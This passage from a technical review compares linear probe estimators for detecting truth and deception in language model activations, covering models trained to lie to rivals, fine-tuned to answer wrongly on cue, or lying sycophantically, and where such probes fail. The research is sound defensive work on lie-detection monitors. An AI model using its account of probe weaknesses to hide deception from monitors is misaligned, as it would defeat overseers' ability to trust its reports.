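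| Test set | Full activations | 19 components chosen by the language model | Greedy search | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

On both datasets, these 19 components also did clearly better than the 19 with the greatest variance. But the ratings were far from perfect at predicting transfer. Component 62, which the search selected for both the report and sandbagging, contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, and it scored 6. The search also selected component 9 for both, although GPT-5-mini gave it only 3 because it seemed to contrast talk of medical leave with project status. Each description is based on 16 examples, and nobody checked whether the model's behaviour depends on these components.

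The study covers one model, one layer and one training set of 231 labelled examples, 59 of them honest. It uses only logistic regression, so it can't show whether a difference of means or LDA would have needed the same repair. With the estimator held fixed, the choice of subspace changed the AUROC by more than 0.2.

### When two labels coincide

Choosing a better subspace or estimator can help only if something in the training data, or in the researcher's judgement, distinguishes the intended property from competing properties. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines a case where the labels can't distinguish them. A system prompt gives a model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose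 meanings change from trial to trial so that a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model behaves honestly. In these conversations, the true bit always matches the answer that the task prescribes. If two properties have identical labels on every training example, an estimator receives identical input for both and must return the same direction. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. It applies to all four estimators, with any penalty or amount of shrinkage, and to nonlinear probes.

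In conversations with rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so a probe with an AUROC of $a$ for truth has an AUROC of $1 - a$ for the prescribed answer. A probe that had learned the prescribed answer would therefore have an AUROC near zero for truth, so a near-zero AUROC does not show that the model has stopped representing the truth.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, until it answered falsely in every test conversation with a rival. At the final layer, a logistic regression fitted on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth in rival conversations, over three training runs. A logistic regression fitted on conversations of both kinds reached 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still recover the true bit.

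This comparison overstates the benefit of separating the labels alone, because the second probe had about twice as many training examples as well as labelled examples of deception. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a stored copy of the input. Simple copying is less likely in a variant where an instructed Gemma model had to compare two numbers to get the bit. There, a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers.

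When two properties are perfectly aliased in the training data, a probe may track either one. In a Llama model and a Mistral model that had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, probes trained on ally conversations scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In the models whose final-layer probes inverted, ally-trained probes at some earlier layers reached 1.000. The layer or some detail of the fit can therefore determine which property a probe tracks, and presumably the choice of estimator can too. A high score on more ally conversations would not be evidence that the probe tracks the right property.

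A second experiment shows that such a score guarantees little. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. Jayabahu fitted a separate probe on the ally conversations for each wording, and the probes' AUROCs for truth in rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single frozen probe, fitted under one reference wording and applied to all 14, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations. Both were logistic regressions with the same penalty.

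A researcher who looked only at the refitted probes might wrongly conclude that some wordings make the model hide the truth. Freezing the probe avoids that mistake but isn't always better. When Jayabahu applied a frozen probe from the game with a stated bit to the variant where the model has to infer the bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although probes refitted on the variant reached 1.000.

The polarity problem has the same structure, since "true" and "true if affirmative, false if negated" give identical labels to affirmative statements. Datasets that instruct models to deceive have a partial version of this problem. In Kumar's data, the models may have answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the cases where they were told to lie. If half of the prompts asked for honesty and the models always complied with those, "told to lie" and "lied" would agree on about 80% to 86% of the examples.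 Kumar's labels follow the instruction, so the probes learned to detect the instruction to lie, whether or not the reply was false.

A researcher can separate the competing labels only with training examples on which they differ. Such examples are easy to write for negation, but for deception they have to include labelled cases where the model deceives somebody, and an operator may have none if nobody has yet caught the model lying.

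## Transfer between datasets of true and false statements

Many comparisons of estimators use true and false statements, which researchers can write even when they have no confirmed lies to train on. Researchers usually fit a probe on statements about one subject, such as which country a city is in, and test it on statements about another, such as the meanings of Spanish words.

### Curated statements and their opposites

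Marks and Tegmark ran this test in 2023, and their 2024 revision compares Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They fitted probes using logistic regression, the difference of means and contrast-consistent search (CCS), which is unsupervised. They measured the probes' accuracy on eleven datasets of true and false statements, including three messier collections from earlier work. They centred the activations and set every threshold to zero, so the accuracies depend mostly on the probes' directions.

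True statements are usually also likely text, so a probe could succeed by detecting likely text. Among the Spanish translations, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the log probability that the 70B model gave the statement. To control for this, Marks and Tegmark built a "likely" dataset of 10,000 passages with no factual claim, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained on it did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on other datasets, especially where truth and probability are negatively correlated. The correlation is −0.89 for negated translations, because the word's actual meaning is the most likely text after "does not mean". The models therefore represent something related to truth besides how likely a text is.

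The difference of means did worse than the other two methods at 7B and about as well on average at 13B and 70B. At 7B, the top principal components of the number comparisons grouped statements by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". A difference of means doesn't correct for this kind of variation, which may be why it did worse. At 70B, however, the difference of means did poorly when trained on city statements and their negations, but well when trained on number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark list this as an open question.

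Adding opposite statements to the training data improved transfer. Negated city statements helped mainly with negated translations, while adding "x is smaller than y" to "x is larger than y" helped even on datasets unrelated to numbers. When statements and their opposites appear in equal numbers, a feature whose correlation with truth reverses between them cancels out of the difference of means. This training data is therefore about as favourable as possible to the simplest estimator.

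Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of this transfer the wording alone could explain. Garg trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences of the same training statements, without a language model, and compared their accuracies with those Marks and Tegmark had published for the difference of means.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Difference of means, 13B | Difference of means, 70B |
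|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the wording doesn't help, so the probes must be using something the model computes. In the last row, however, a "larger than" statement that begins with "ninety" is usually true, so a classifier that uses only the words gets 99% of held-out "larger than" statements right but every "smaller than" statement wrong. The 13B probe did almost the same, which suggests that it had learned which number is larger, not whether the statement is true.

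Marks and Tegmark found that probes transfer better in larger models. This was true on average, but on negated city statements the 70B probe scored well below chance while the 13B probe reached 0.75. All these figures are for one estimator, so they don't show how the methods rank. But at 13B, accuracy varies from 0.07 to 0.97 depending on the datasets, a much larger gap than any average difference between the estimators at that size.

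Marks and Tegmark used LDA only on held-out statements from the training dataset. They therefore published no test of how well LDA transfers.

### Eighteen datasets and the poor transfer of LDA

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, supplied that test. Its author trained probes on Llama-2-13b-chat with eight methods:

- difference of means, LDA and logistic regression
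- PCA and linear artificial tomography (LAT), which use labels only to choose the sign
- CCS
- "grouped" PCA and "grouped" logistic regression, which first subtract the average activation of all the answers to a question

The 18 datasets came from Burns and colleagues, Zou and colleagues, and Marks and Tegmark. Many are question-answering tasks, where "true" means the correct answer to a question such as whether a film review is positive. Each probe was trained on 400 questions. Across ten layers, there were 1,440 probes and about 26,000 tests.

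The main measure was recovered accuracy, the accuracy of a transferred probe divided by that of the best probe trained directly on the test dataset. If direct training reaches 99% and a transferred probe reaches 90%, the transferred probe recovers 91%. This measure can make transfer look better than it is on hard datasets. If direct training reached only 60%, random guessing, with 50% accuracy, would recover 83%. When asked about this, the author replied that the direct accuracies had looked sensible but did not list them.

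The best probe was a difference of means at layer 21, trained on DBpedia, a dataset for classifying encyclopedia entries by topic. It recovered 92.8% on average. This is weak evidence for the difference of means, because the best result among 1,440 candidates is partly luck, and other methods did nearly as well with the same layer and training set. Most methods performed similarly when averaged over all layers and datasets. Methods that use labels did somewhat better than those that don't, and grouped PCA clearly beat ordinary PCA.

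LDA was the exception, doing better than the difference of means on held-out data from the training dataset but clearly worse than the other methods on new datasets. Samuel Marks replied in a comment that he and Tegmark had found the same pattern, though he gave no numbers.

The result may depend on whether LDA used shrinkage. The author's code calls scikit-learn, whose LDA applies no shrinkage by default, and the post doesn't mention any. The training set had at most 2,000 activations (400 questions with up to five answers each), and each activation had 5,120 coordinates. With fewer activations than coordinates, LDA without shrinkage loses much of the class difference to sampling error.

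Sampling error can't be the whole explanation, because it would also have hurt LDA on the training dataset, where LDA did better than the difference of means. More likely, LDA amplified low-variance directions that helped on one dataset and were useless or misleading on the others. Shrinkage limits this amplification. Logistic regression also accounts for variation within the classes, and it transferred about as well as the other methods. The study is therefore good evidence against LDA without shrinkage, but not against correcting for covariance in general. Repeating it with several amounts of shrinkage would be an easy way to settle the question.

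Weak evidence suggests that shrinkage would help. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites work on hallucinations in which L2-penalized logistic regression matches more complex probes, and LDA with shrinkage closes most of the gap between linear and nonlinear probes. This doesn't establish how well LDA with shrinkage transfers between datasets.

The scoring also favoured the difference of means. On all but two datasets, a probe was correct if it scored the right answer to a question higher than the wrong answer. Anything the two answers share, such as the topic or length of the question, cancels in this comparison. LDA's main advantage is that it removes such variation, so it helps little when answers are scored in pairs. LDA might do relatively better in a monitor, which scores one reply at a time.

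In the same discussion, however, Marks added that in the 13B model, training probes on negated statements helped with other negated statements but usually made transfer to affirmative ones slightly worse. A probe trained only on affirmative city statements did better on Spanish translations than one trained on both kinds.

### More complex probes and more capable models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether finding a truth direction requires a sophisticated probe. They compared the difference of means, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a small neural network. They chose the layer by the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, so the choice didn't depend on any probe's score.

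They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, in eight Llama models.

| Models | Topics with AUROC above 0.5, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onward, the differences between the four probes were negligible. Bao and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the probe. However, their threshold for success is very low, since an AUROC of 0.51 would meet it. The experiment is also a poor test of estimators, because no method can isolate the general truth direction using affirmative statements alone.

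In a second set of tests, Bao and colleagues gave the probes for Llama-3.1-8B more training data, using all the simple statements, affirmative and negated. They tested the probes on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, and on trivia questions that the model had answered itself. The SVM had the best AUROC and the best-calibrated probabilities. Bao and colleagues partly credit Platt scaling, an extra step that turns the SVM's scores into probabilities. Platt scaling can explain the calibration but not the AUROC, because it rescales the scores without changing their order.

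The direction found by logistic regression approaches the SVM's as its regularization penalty approaches zero, so the SVM may outperform logistic regression only because the two were regularized differently. On questions whose answers were in the prompt, results for logistic regression and the neural network varied more between repeated runs than those for the SVM and the difference of means.

Probes trained on simple statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on a separate part of MMLU. The simple statements are cleaner than the MMLU data but come from a different source, so one would expect probes trained on them to do worse if the shift between datasets were the main problem.

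Bao and colleagues also used the SVM probe to filter the model's trivia answers. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and accuracy rose from 55.3% across all answers to 64.1% among the accepted ones. These figures imply that the probe rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the correct ones. Most of the wrong answers were presumably honest mistakes, so this is evidence about detecting errors rather than lies.

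The ranking of simple probes is fairly consistent when they are tested on data from the same source as their training data. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and a linear SVM had the highest accuracy on held-out statements, the difference of means had reasonable accuracy, and a neural network did worse. This result doesn't show that logistic regression would transfer better to other datasets.

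### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues compared the difference of means, LDA and logistic regression directly on transfer, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built a collection called FLEED, named after its five kinds of truth:

- **fictional**, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- **logical**, such as "99 < 100"
- **empirical**, such as the number of human chromosomes
- **ethical**, where the assistant judges whether an action is wrong
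- **definitional**, such as the number of sides of a triangle

The ethical set has about 4,000 examples. The other four sets have about 1,200 each, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote their claims. It made the false versions in several ways, such as inserting "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong name, so that no single pattern would reveal the label.

Ying and colleagues trained probes on one kind of truth, tested them on the others, and averaged the AUROCs. They tried every combination of estimator and way of combining tokens at five layers, with and without rescaling the activations. Logistic regression on the average activation of the reply did best, and they then tuned its penalty to $10^{-4}$. They plot the comparison but don't state the margin in the text, so the result supports choosing logistic regression but doesn't show that the choice matters much.

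The procedure also somewhat favoured logistic regression, because Ying and colleagues had already used it to choose the five candidate layers. They don't describe a comparable search over shrinkage for LDA. They selected the estimator on mostly easy transfers, such as definitional to empirical truth, where the AUROC is 0.99, so a different estimator could be better on the hard ones.

The hard transfers involve lies. To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again on behalf of a user with impressive credentials who preferred a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model gave up its original answer to agree with the user, which it did 8.5% of the time. In the honest examples, the user prefers the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both classes, so a probe can't separate them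 by detecting agreement.

Probes trained on any single FLEED set largely failed here, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One possible reason is that some of these examples aren't lies. The model changed its answer more often when it was less confident, and deferring to an expert when unsure can be honest. But Ying and colleagues found much the same result when they kept only cases where the model's first answer was correct, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

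The same probes also failed on the "expectation-inverted" examples, in which an instruction to pretend to be dishonest makes true statements count as lies. Training on all the datasets together fixed both problems, and a single linear probe then did well on all of them. For one linear probe to do well on both ordinary and inverted statements, the instruction must change how true and false statements differ inside the model. If it only added the same vector to every activation, the class difference in the inverted data would be exactly $-\delta$, and any probe with an AUROC of $a$ on ordinary statements would score $1-a$ on the inverted ones.

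The joint probe shows that a single direction can work well on all the datasets it was trained on. Its test examples came from those same datasets, so it doesn't show that diverse training data solves transfer. No test left one kind of lie out of the joint training to see whether the probe would still detect it, and Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

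They also showed that an estimator can easily miss a general direction. They repeatedly fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations and fitted another. After they had removed the directions that several datasets share, new probes still separated true from false statements on their own dataset but were near chance on the others. The activations therefore contain both general and narrow truth directions, and either kind can give high accuracy on the training dataset. An ordinary probe usually mixes the two, in proportions that depend on the estimator, its penalty and the data.

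Further training of the model can also change these proportions. Probes trained on the FLEED sets other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70B base model, and 0.62 in the model after chat training. Both results used logistic regression with a penalty of 1.

### A similarity measure that predicts transfer

Two probes can have very different directions and still give almost the same scores, so the cosine of the angle between their directions, which researchers often use to compare probes, can be very misleading. Suppose that the activations have variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0.0001 in the second. The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 10)$ have a cosine of 0.10, but their scores have a correlation of 0.995, because the coordinate on which they disagree hardly varies. Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. Ying and colleagues estimate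 that their data have fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192.

They therefore weight the cosine by $T$, the covariance of all the test activations regardless of class:

$$\cos_T(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top T\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top T\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top T\, w_B}}.$$

Ying and colleagues call the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For each pair of datasets, they compared a probe trained on the first with a probe trained on the second, weighting the cosine by the second dataset's covariance. This similarity explained 98% of the variance in the first probe's AUROC on the second dataset, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

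Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) derive this relationship in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. Let $s$ be the transferred probe's sensitivity index on the new dataset, written $d'_B$ earlier. With Gaussian scores, its AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$. If the reference probe is the LDA direction of the new dataset, which has balanced and well-separated classes, the weighted cosine is approximately $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$. Both are S-shaped functions of $s$ that flatten at similar rates, so AUROC plotted against the weighted cosine is nearly a straight line with a slope of about $1/\sqrt\pi = 0.56$.

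| Sensitivity index $s$ | Weighted cosine | AUROC | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The relationship held in all eight conditions they tested, which covered three models, several layers, and tasks such as gender classification as well as truth. $R^2$ was never below 0.93, whereas for the ordinary cosine it fell as low as 0.06. Their explanation of why one line fits every dataset is less well supported. It requires the classes to be very far apart, and they estimate separations of at least 22 in every condition, and at least 88 on the truth datasets at layer 33 of the 70B model. Even at a separation of 22, a classifier would essentially never make a mistake. These estimates are probably much too high, because they were calculated from only a few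 hundred to a few thousand examples in 8,192 dimensions.

A difference-of-means probe and a logistic regression probe may rank the test examples almost identically even if the ordinary cosine between them is low. The weighted cosine shows whether they do, and computing it for two given probes requires activations from the new source but no labels.

Predicting AUROC from the weighted cosine requires labels from the new dataset to train the reference probe. Anyone with those labels could measure the AUROC directly, so the weighted cosine is more useful for explaining transfer than for choosing an estimator in advance.

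$R^2$ on the truth datasets was 0.98 or 0.99 with logistic regression or LDA as the reference probe, but 0.79 with a difference of means. The theory requires the reference probe to be close to the best direction for its own dataset, so the lower $R^2$ suggests that the difference of means often isn't close to that direction.

Correlations between coordinates evidently matter too. When Ying and colleagues kept each coordinate's variance but ignored the correlations, $R^2$ fell from 0.98 to 0.44. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before taking a difference of means ignores the same correlations, so it is unlikely to capture most of what LDA adds.

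### When truth is not a leading component

In the larger Llama 2 models, the top two principal components separate true from false statements in Marks and Tegmark's curated datasets. In FLEED, true and false statements are thoroughly mixed along the directions of greatest variance. Logistic regression still separates them almost perfectly, so the activations do distinguish them, but along directions of lower variance.

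The difference comes from how much the statements vary in ways other than truth. Statements that share a template and a topic differ in little else, whereas the FLEED statements cover many subjects and several kinds of falsehood. The models, layers and tokens differ too, so the two sets of plots aren't a controlled comparison. Still, a monitor has to read text far more varied than FLEED, so if the top component already fails to capture truth in FLEED, it is unlikely to capture dishonesty in ordinary conversations.

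Ying and colleagues take the mixing as a sign that their datasets are well controlled. The mixing rules out a very prominent difference between the classes, but an accidental feature can also lie along a direction with little variance. Such a feature wouldn't appear in the plots, yet LDA or a logistic regression with a penalty as small as $10^{-4}$ could give it a large weight.

### From statements to conversations

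Datasets of clearly true or false statements are well suited to comparing estimators because the labels are nearly certain, there are plenty of examples, and a researcher can change one property at a time. These datasets test whether a model recognizes a false sentence. In most of these experiments, the model isn't lying, because it only reads statements that someone else wrote, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada."

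In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) took a small step towards conversations by putting about 5,200 true and false statements into short dialogues in which an assistant says something true or false. They also made longer versions in which the conversation continues after that reply. Their linear probe used the last token's activation in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and they tested it on topics that were not in its training data.

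Probes trained on bare statements transferred well to dialogues that ended with the assistant's claim, but very poorly to dialogues that continued after it. Training on short dialogues instead of statements didn't help, and neither did using Bürger and colleagues' detector. This is probably because the last token of a longer dialogue carries less information about an earlier claim. If so, no estimator could fully recover that information from the last token.

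Changing the text worked better. When Ichmoukhamedov and Martens ended every dialogue with the same question about whether it contained a lie, transfer from short to long dialogues improved greatly. Ending with a request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the gain came from making every dialogue end the same way. Transfer between different short formats sometimes got slightly worse.

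Even these results are somewhat optimistic. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations separately for each format and topic, which removes the shifts that would make a fixed threshold fail. A monitor scoring a single reply in an unfamiliar format can't do this. The researchers also wrote the assistant's replies in advance, so neither model generated the false statements itself.

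## Models trained to answer wrongly on cue

To test a lie detector, researchers need a model that gives false answers when it could give true ones, and they need to know which answers are false. Mallen and Belrose built such models, which they call "quirky", by fine-tuning open-weight language models with up to 12 billion parameters. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and wrongly, according to a fixed rule, when it contains "Bob".

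### One sum with two answers

Suppose that Bob's rule adds 1 to the first digit of every correct sum. The model sees an equation and has to say whether it is true:

| Equation | Correct answer | Model's answer with "Alice" | Model's answer with "Bob" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 + 25 = 59 | true | true | false |
| 34 + 25 = 69 | false | false | true |

A researcher trains a probe on Alice prompts only, freezes its direction, and scores it on Bob prompts. A probe that tracks whether an equation is true still ranks true equations above false ones, while a probe that tracks what the model is about to answer reverses the ranking, and its AUROC drops below 0.5. The correct labels come from arithmetic, so the researcher knows whether the model's answer was false.

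With Alice, the truth and the model's answer agree unless the model makes a mistake, which is the perfect aliasing that Jayabahu describes. Mallen and Belrose found that probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth anyway. A plausible reason is that by these layers the model has computed whether the equation is true but has not fully prepared its answer.

The choice of layer therefore matters a lot in this test. Mallen and Belrose use the "earliest informative layer", the first layer where the probe's AUROC minus 0.5 reaches 95% of its maximum over all layers, measured on held-out questions of the same type as the training questions. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.98, the earliest informative layer is the first with an AUROC of at least $0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.48 = 0.956$. Finding it requires no labels from Bob prompts, so an operator who has never caught the model answering falsely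 could use this method.

### From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones

In the hardest version of the test, researchers train the probe on Alice's easy questions and test it on Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers only on easy questions but want to know whether it is truthful on hard ones.

The 2024 version of the study scores probes by how much of a performance gap they recover. It compares the probe with the model's own answers:

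$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe, Bob}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{model, Bob}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{model, Alice}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{model, Bob}}}.$$

For example, suppose the model's answers to hard questions have an AUROC of 0.95 with Alice and 0.25 with Bob, a gap of 0.70. A probe that scores 0.733 on Bob's questions recovers $(0.733 - 0.25)/0.70 = 69\%$ of the gap. A probe that recovers 100% is as accurate on Bob's questions as the model's answers are on Alice's.

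A share of zero means the probe is no better than the model's false answers, which is a low bar. In the example, random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and recovers 36% of the gap. The measure also becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the model scores 0.70 with Alice and 0.60 with Bob, a change of 0.02 in the probe's AUROC moves the share by 20 percentage points. This may be why the results for the capitals and authors datasets are noisy.

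The best method in the 2024 version recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, but 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions. This 14-point drop is larger than any difference between logistic regression and the difference of means in the averages below.

Difficulty is still a problem for newer methods. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested methods that use either no labels or only labels on easy tasks. Ensembles and combinations of the two approaches sometimes did better, but no technique reliably performed well on the paper's three challenges.

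### How the ranking changed between versions

In December 2023, Mallen and Belrose published results for arithmetic alone and concluded that the difference of means generalized best. In the 2024 version, which covers 12 datasets, no estimator is clearly best.

| Estimator | 2023, arithmetic, AUROC | 2024, 12 datasets, share recovered | 2024, contrast pairs, share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
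| Logistic regression | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| LDA | 0.73 | 0.60 | – |
| CRC (top principal component of pair differences) | 0.69 | – | 0.54 |

The difference of means still beat logistic regression, but its lead fell from 0.07 in AUROC to 0.01 in share recovered. With the gap in the worked example, that 0.01 would be only 0.007 in AUROC.

The earlier result held up on arithmetic itself, at least for addition:

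| 2024 dataset | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Natural language inference (NLI) | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Logistic regression beats the difference of means on NLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) by more than it loses on addition. If the average gives every dataset equal weight, leaving out addition would put both methods at about 0.67. The overall order therefore depends on which tasks the researchers included, and a different selection could have reversed it.

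The effect of accidental features is one possible explanation. Addition problems share a template and differ mainly in their numbers, so less nuisance variation affects the difference of means. Logistic regression can pick up details of short sums that don't carry over to long ones. NLI sentences vary much more in subject and wording, and logistic regression can learn to discount that variation. Neither version of the study tests this explanation. Measuring the within-class covariance on both datasets and refitting the regression with several penalties would be a reasonable start.

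The change of measure may have contributed to the change in the averages. On a single model and dataset, the share recovered ranks probes in the same order as AUROC, because it subtracts one constant from AUROC and divides by another. But averages of the two measures can rank probes differently. Suppose the difference of means leads by 0.08 AUROC on a dataset with a gap of 0.8 and trails by 0.03 on one with a gap of 0.2. It then leads by 0.025 in average AUROC but trails by 0.025 in average share recovered, because dividing by the smaller gap magnifies its loss on the second dataset. The 2023 and 2024 averages are therefore not directly comparable, though the reversal between addition and NLI doesn't depend on the averaging.

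### Contrast pairs

In the last column of the results by version, each question's score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two texts in a contrast pair. Scoring questions this way raised the share recovered by 0.07 for logistic regression and by 0.03 for the difference of means. Switching between those two estimators changed the share by 0.01 on ordinary inputs and 0.03 on pairs, so the form of the input mattered at least as much as which of the two was used.

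However, principal components still performed poorly with pairing. CRC recovered 0.54 of the gap, well behind the two methods that use labels on paired inputs.

An operator can build such pairs for yes-or-no questions by appending "yes" and "no", but cannot build them for free-form replies. The ordinary results are therefore a better guide to how a probe would perform on conversations.

### Whether LDA had a fair test

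LDA recovered less than the other two methods on ordinary inputs. This fits the results of *How well do truth probes generalise?*, which tested probes on 18 truth datasets and found that LDA did well on its training dataset and transferred poorly. But the deficit could come from poor transfer or from a poor estimate of the covariance matrix, and the second problem is unusually likely with the quirky models.

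The probes had about 4,000 training examples. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two of the models, have 4,096 coordinates per activation, which puts LDA without shrinkage almost exactly at the error peak. Under the same simplified assumptions as before (equal variance in every direction, and classes three standard deviations apart), classical theory predicts these AUROCs on new data from the training source:

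| Coordinates per activation | Difference of means | LDA without shrinkage (pseudo-inverse) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2,048 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 4,096 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 5,120 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

If Mallen and Belrose used LDA without shrinkage, LDA's deficit should be largest in models with 4,096 coordinates and smaller in narrower and wider ones. Averaging over models of different sizes would hide this pattern.

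The paper does not say how they estimated the covariance or whether they shrank it. EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, did have suitable code. In June 2023, half a year before the paper, norabelrose (2023), in *Use shrinkage for (cross-)covariance estimation*, wrote that the group's concept-erasure library had adopted a shrinkage formula. This is the GitHub account of Nora Belrose, who co-wrote the quirky-models paper. Belrose soon replaced the formula with one that doesn't assume Gaussian data. The new code sets the amount of shrinkage to

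$$\alpha = \frac{D/n}{1 - D/d}, \qquad D = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma^2)},$$

where $D$ is an effective number of dimensions. With $D = 200$, $n = 4{,}000$ and $d = 4{,}096$, $\alpha$ is about 0.05. That is equivalent to a ridge of 5.5% of the average variance. It sounds small, but if most of the variance lies in a few hundred directions, the typical direction has far less than the average variance, and even this ridge would strongly limit how much LDA amplifies it.

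The code exists, but the LDA probes may not have used it. LDA's average deficit of 0.09 is smaller than expected if it had collapsed in every model with 4,096 coordinates. This suggests some regularization, but only weakly, because real activations don't vary equally in all directions. The study therefore shows that one unspecified version of LDA did worse than the difference of means, but not how a well-shrunk version would do.

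### An attempt to improve on the simple methods

In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere began developing VINC-S, a probing method intended to generalize more reliably, and later tested it on the quirky models. They describe the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful. VINC-S chooses the unit vector $w$ that maximizes

$$w^\top\left(\alpha A_{\text{var}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{cons}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}\right) w.$$

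The four matrices reward different properties of the scores:

- $A_{\text{var}}$ rewards scores that vary widely between statements.
- $A_{\text{inv}}$ rewards scores that stay the same when somebody rephrases a statement.
- $A_{\text{cons}}$ rewards opposite scores for the two members of a contrast pair.
- $A_{\text{sup}}$ rewards a large gap between the mean scores of labelled true and false statements.

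The difference of means and CRC are special cases, so a search over the weights can compare them with everything in between.

The paraphrase term looks promising on paper, because it can do some of LDA's work without inverting a covariance matrix. In the two-coordinate example of truth and formality, suppose that paraphrases differ in formality and noise but not in truth. $A_{\text{inv}}$ is then $-\Sigma$. Adding it with equal weight to a supervision matrix of $\delta\delta^\top/4$ gives

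$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1.25 & -2 \\ -2 & -2.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top eigenvector of this matrix points along $(1, -0.78)$, close to the LDA direction of $(1, -0.89)$. Its AUROC is 0.98, compared with 0.83 for the difference of means. Unlike LDA, the method would discount only the variation between paraphrases, so a researcher could choose which nuisance features to ignore.

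The gain on the quirky models was far smaller. EleutherAI trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, with a uniform template around the paraphrases, and averaged the AUROCs over all layers and datasets:

| Method | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference of means | 0.63 |
| CRC | 0.611 |

The best settings all included the variance term and left out the consistency term. EleutherAI chose them using the transfer results, so even the lead of 0.018 is slightly overstated. Paraphrase invariance may have helped a little. The labels helped somewhat, but no more than the variance term did, which is surprising given how far CRC fell behind the supervised methods in the 2024 comparison. Negation consistency made results worse, although it had seemed to be the theoretical justification for CRC.

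These averages include layers that nobody would choose for a monitor. At the earliest informative layer, nearly every setting that included the variance term worked well. EleutherAI switched to averages over all layers partly because the methods differed so little at that layer. An operator would gain more from choosing a good layer than from tuning the four weights.

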